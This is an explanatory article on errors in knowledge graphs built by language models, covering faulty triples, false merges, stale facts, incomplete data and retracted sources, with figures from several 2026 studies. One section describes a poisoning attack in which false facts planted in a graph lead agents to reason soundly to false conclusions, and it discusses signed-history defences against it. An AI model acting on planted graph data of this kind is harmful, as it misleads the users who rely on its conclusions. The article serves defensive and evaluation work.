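Many graphs now use triples that an LLM extracted from documents. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) reports that the model may produce a plausible fact that the text doesn't contain, and that its output can change with the wording of the prompt. It also reports that adding examples to the prompt improves the format, but that the model then produces too many relations like those in the examples and overlooks others.

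A check reported in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) found problems in 2.4% of 6,014 triples that an LLM extracted while researching 100 questions. In 1.48% of the triples, the relation was connected to the evidence but not directly stated in it. Another 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted the relation's direction or meaning. One of the distorted triples reversed the true causality by listing media misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people as something that worsens the legal barriers transgender people face.

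Reversed links are hard to catch automatically. *An Error Taxonomy for Property Graph Data* (Restat, Bruns and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reversed link often joins entity types that the relation allows, so a program that checks only types will accept it.

Small error rates add up when a claim combines several triples. If 2.4% of triples are faulty and the faults are independent, a claim that needs three triples has a 7% chance of including at least one faulty one.

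Some graphs are probably much worse. In *AgentKGV* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 451 triples from an automatically built Korean enterprise graph and found 114 (25%) to be false. The researchers assembled this set to test a fact-checking system, so its error rate may differ from the whole graph's.

### Two entities under one identifier

A graph can also be wrong even when every triple was correct before it was added. Restat and colleagues give the example of two singles called "Hello", one by Adele and one by Lionel Richie, that are merged into one node. Lionel Richie is then two links away from the record label XL, although he never signed with it. Each link is true of one of the songs, so an auditor who checks each link against its source may find nothing wrong.

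The same thing could happen in the Drug A graph if two proteins shared an abbreviation and a curator gave them one identifier. Drug A might inhibit the first protein, while only the second is associated with Disease D. The two links in the agent's claim would meet at the same identifier, as a multi-hop claim requires, but they would be about different proteins.

People who reviewed merges for *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) found less obvious cases. One merge combined two women named Eleonora Gonzaga who lived about a century apart. Another combined GSettings, the interface Linux programs use to read and write their settings, with dconf, the software that usually stores them.

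The opposite of a false merge is a split, where one entity has several identifiers. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) describes breast cancer appearing as four separate disease nodes, so a query for drugs linked to one node misses drugs linked only to the other three. A false merge instead adds wrong links that spread through later queries.

To look for false merges, an auditor can examine the entity where two links meet and check whether its other properties make sense together. A single with two performers from different decades, for example, deserves a closer look. If the merge overwrote the conflicting property, only the original records will show that there were two entities.

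### Outdated facts

Some triples were true when someone entered them but are now false. Restat and colleagues mention an album whose musicians changed its title before the release. The graph still lists the working title, and nothing in it shows that this title is old.

A fixed snapshot preserves every outdated fact, so to check whether a claim is still true, an auditor should also run the same calls on the newest snapshot and report the two results separately.

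A fact can also be correct for one date while the question is about another. Lunyakin (2026), in *Auditable by Construction*, tested a graph-based system on 145 questions about companies' financial reports. For questions that named a fiscal year or other period, 20.5% of the evidence the system selected came from a different period. When asked for Amazon's net income in 2019, the system ranked the right page first and answered correctly, but it also selected two items from 2017.

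The system never selected evidence about the wrong company in 426 items, because such evidence was ineligible. A matching period only raised an item's score, so the system could still select evidence from the wrong period. Lunyakin plans to make the period a strict requirement too. An agent's tools can enforce the same requirement on a knowledge graph if each triple includes the dates between which it holds and the tools filter by those dates.

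### Deliberate corruption

Someone with write access can deliberately add false facts to a graph. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) found that agents often accept such facts and reason soundly from them to false conclusions. Hashing the snapshot doesn't protect against this if the false facts were added before the export, because the published hash then matches the corrupted graph.

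Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose giving each entity in the graph a signed history. Whenever an import, a source-code commit or an administrator creates or changes an entity, the system would sign a hash that ties the entity's new state to that event. If somebody then edited the entity for Protein P directly in the database, its contents would no longer match the last valid signature, and the agent would see a warning that the entity was unverified. Query results would also include who created each entity, when it last changed and where the change came from.

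The researchers have not built or tested this design. It would expose edits that bypass the normal route into the graph and give an auditor a list of changes to investigate. But a signature shows only where an entry came from. A false triple that arrives through the normal import process gets a valid signature, as does an edit by a dishonest curator who is allowed to sign.

### Missing facts

The agent might also query snapshot 12 for all of Drug A's trials and get only Trial T1. This supports the claim that the graph lists no other trial of Drug A, but not the claim that there has been no other trial, because somebody may have run one that nobody entered in the graph. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) states more generally that if a graph may be incomplete, an empty query result doesn't establish that something is false in the real world.

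Whether "not in the graph" means "false" depends on which assumption applies. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, set out the usual three as a procedure. If a fact is stored or follows from stored facts by a rule, it is true. If the graph explicitly states that it is false, it is false. Otherwise, the fact is missing, and the answer depends on the assumption:

| Assumption | How to read a missing fact |
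|---|---|
| Open world | Unknown |
| Closed world | False |
| Locally closed world | False if someone has declared the relation complete, otherwise unknown |

In one of the paper's examples, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that the service passed its tests but doesn't mention approval. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown whether the service may go live. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is no. Under the local closed-world assumption, the answer is no only if the relation "may go live" is on the list of complete relations. A complete list of approvals isn't enough, since the scheme never concludes that something is false just because one rule for deriving it failed. That is sensible, because another rule might allow the service to go live.

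The complete part of the graph must also cover the whole question. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, write this as a condition on two scopes. If S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence, a missing fact justifies the answer "no" only when the evidence is complete over S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E)

Suppose the Drug A graph imports every trial from a complete European register. Finding only T1 would then justify the claim that Drug A has had no other trial in Europe, but not that it has had none elsewhere.

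Models don't apply these rules reliably. Belardinelli and colleagues gave six models the same facts under each of the three assumptions and stated the assumption in the prompt. They counted a scenario as correct only if the model got all three versions right. On the 192 scenarios where the assumption could change the answer, scores ranged from 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 99.3% for Llama 4 Maverick. Several models were too cautious. When a relation was on the list of complete relations, Mistral Medium 3.5 correctly answered "false" only 57.0% of the time and often answered "unknown" instead. It made no mistakes when the relation was missing from the list.

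Min and colleagues mostly found the opposite error. They kept the question and the listed facts the same and changed only the description of what the source covered. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B answered "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of cases with insufficient evidence. Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced these rates to 28%, 12% and 25%. But when only the type of source implied that a list was partial, the models still identified the list as partial in at most 22% of cases.

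Another test used real drug labels. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw a single subsection of a label's warnings, it wrongly treated that subsection as the full set of warnings in 59% of cases. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, it made no such mistakes.

The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but the tasks may explain much of the contrast. Belardinelli and colleagues specified which relations were complete, while Min and colleagues usually left the models to infer this from a description. It would be safer not to have the model decide which relations are complete. With each snapshot, the graph's curators can publish a list of complete relations, stating the scope and date for which each is complete and who vouches for it. A program can then check an agent's "no" against the list, provided the recorded result was not truncated. The list may be wrong, so an auditor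 should treat it as another claim that needs a source.

### From the triple to its source

For the other kinds of error, an auditor can check the triple against its source text if the extraction step stores the passage each triple came from, as GraphRAGProv does. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues note that an LLM can supply the passage along with the triple. A person can then read the passage and judge whether it states the fact.

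A link to a passage may work and still be wrong. In Lunyakin's finance graph, each piece of evidence had a chain of links leading to it from the company, through a filing and a page. Some chains shared links, and each shared link stored only one citation identifier, which a later record could overwrite. Someone following such a chain would reach the evidence without hitting a broken link, but the stored citation could belong to a different piece of evidence.

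Lunyakin found the defect because the audit compared each stored citation with the evidence it was meant to identify and counted the failures. A check that only counted how many chains reached any target would have reported complete success. After a correction to the graph, the final run had no such failures among its 426 selected items.

Reproducible retrieval did not ensure accurate answers. Two independent runs of the retrieval step gave identical selections for all 145 questions, but a strict automatic scorer accepted only 11% of the answers. On a sample of 30 questions, another model accepted 30%. The system used a small model on a hard benchmark, so errors in the graph did not necessarily cause the wrong answers.

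Yan, Martiniani and colleagues (2026) checked the links in *AskChem*, a search system for chemistry papers. An LLM extracted 2.4 million claims from 147,000 papers, and each claim comes with a quotation and the paper's DOI. The system also has 171,342 links that record how claims relate, for example that one supports, extends or contradicts another. One of the researchers, an expert in the field, examined 148 of these links and could judge 146 of them. The relation type was correct in 143 of those 146 (97.9%).

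This is a good result, although it comes from a single checker who helped build the system. If the sample is representative, about 3,500 of the links still have the wrong type. The check also covered only the links between claims, not whether each claim represents its paper correctly. Yan and colleagues state that a DOI and a quotation make a claim traceable but don't prove that the model interpreted the source correctly. A quotation can be accurate while the claim leaves out a condition, such as the dose or temperature.

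Reading every passage by hand is impossible for a graph with millions of triples, so Heo and colleagues trained a small model to check them. The model turns a triple into a search query, reads the documents it finds, and rewrites the query if they don't show whether the triple is true. Its F1 averaged 0.87 across true and false triples on a benchmark where the researchers had made the false ones by swapping in a similar object.

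On the Korean graph, where the false triples were real extraction errors, the average fell to 0.61. The best version of the system scored only 0.44 at identifying false triples, compared with 0.40 for a checker that called every triple false. Larger models may do better, but a high score on artificial errors is a poor guide to performance on real ones.

### When a source is withdrawn

A triple can match its source and still be false because the source was wrong. When a journal retracts a paper, the graph's maintainers have to find everything that depended on it. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) studied how to do this with a graph that Claude Sonnet built from the abstracts of 300 cancer papers. Journals had retracted 61 of those papers.

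The graph contained 24,381 items. The model extracted 2,784 claims, decided in 165 cases that different names referred to the same entity, and wrote 59 summaries of groups of related entities. A program then applied published rules to derive another 21,373 links. Deleting only the claims that came directly from the retracted papers reduced the share of test searches with at least one top-ten result that had lost its basis only from 32.2% to 28.0%.

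If the model generates fresh outputs for each build, comparing graphs built with and without the retracted papers can't show which differences came from the retractions and which from the model's random choices. Choudhary first built the graph twice from the same 300 abstracts, and 29,475 items appeared in only one of the two versions. The versions had no summaries in common. Removing the 61 retracted papers changed only 6,248 items, probably because the software reused stored model outputs where a prompt hadn't changed.

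If graph construction is deterministic, two builds from the same texts are identical, so any difference after removing a paper is due entirely to the removal. Lunyakin's graph has this property, since two independent builds gave the same hash. Storing and reusing the model's outputs can bring the construction of an LLM-built graph closer to deterministic.

Software faults can also damage the graph each time it is rebuilt. During Choudhary's study, the software saved a usage-limit message as the model's answer and reused it for 1,123 prompts. Two builds produced graphs with no extracted facts. A check for empty graphs caught the problem, but a replay would have missed it because it would have returned the same empty results every time.

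Choudhary instead has the model record its evidence when it creates an item. The record lists one or more support sets, each meant to justify the item on its own. When evidence is withdrawn, the item stays if at least one support set contains none of it. The records resemble how-provenance, where the expression x·y + z·y corresponds to the support sets {x, y} and {z, y}. Finding everything to delete took at most 21 milliseconds and no model calls.

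Unlike a how-provenance expression, which the database computes from the query, these records contain the model's own report of its reasons, which may be wrong. Choudhary therefore tested them by deleting the withdrawn evidence, showing the model what was left, and asking five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. Four or five yeses meant the item should stay, one or none meant it should go, and cases with two or three were left out. In one test the withdrawn evidence was the 61 retracted papers, and in another it was every extracted fact that used a relation judged unreliable.

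The table shows how often the prediction from the support sets agreed with the model's later answers.

| Items | Retracted papers | Unreliable relation |
|---|---|---|
| Merged entities | 13 of 19 (68%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| Summaries, one record for the whole text | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Summaries, one record per sentence | 61 of 61 sentences (100%) | 106 of 121 sentences (88%) |

The records for whole summaries failed mainly because of their format. The model listed the evidence for each sentence, but the software treated each set of evidence as enough to support the entire summary. If one sentence still had its evidence, the software kept the whole summary, even when the other sentences had lost theirs. All the errors for these summaries were of this kind. With a separate record for each sentence, maintainers could delete the unsupported sentences and keep the rest. The new format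 also shortened the average sentence from 16 words to 7.

The 33% figure is rough because the first test decided only six summaries. In ten further tests with randomly chosen papers, the records wrongly kept 41% of 109 summaries and 18% of 238 merges. Summaries and merges also differed in a graph of US Supreme Court opinions and in a graph built by Claude Opus, although the error rates varied widely. Both models come from the same company, and the largest collection had only 300 documents.

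Choudhary recommends trusting the records for merges and deleting every summary whose record mentions withdrawn evidence, unless the records cover single sentences. After the retractions, this lowered the share of searches that returned a bad result from 28.0% to 0.4%, and the searches still found 99.9% of what they should have.

When asked again, the model may confirm an item from its own memory even if no remaining paper supports it. Choudhary tried hiding the earlier conclusion and asking only whether two names referred to the same thing, and the models then accepted even more merges, partly because the names looked alike. The test therefore predicts what the model would put in the graph without the retracted papers. To check whether the remaining papers support an item, a person would have to read them, which Choudhary proposes but has not yet done.
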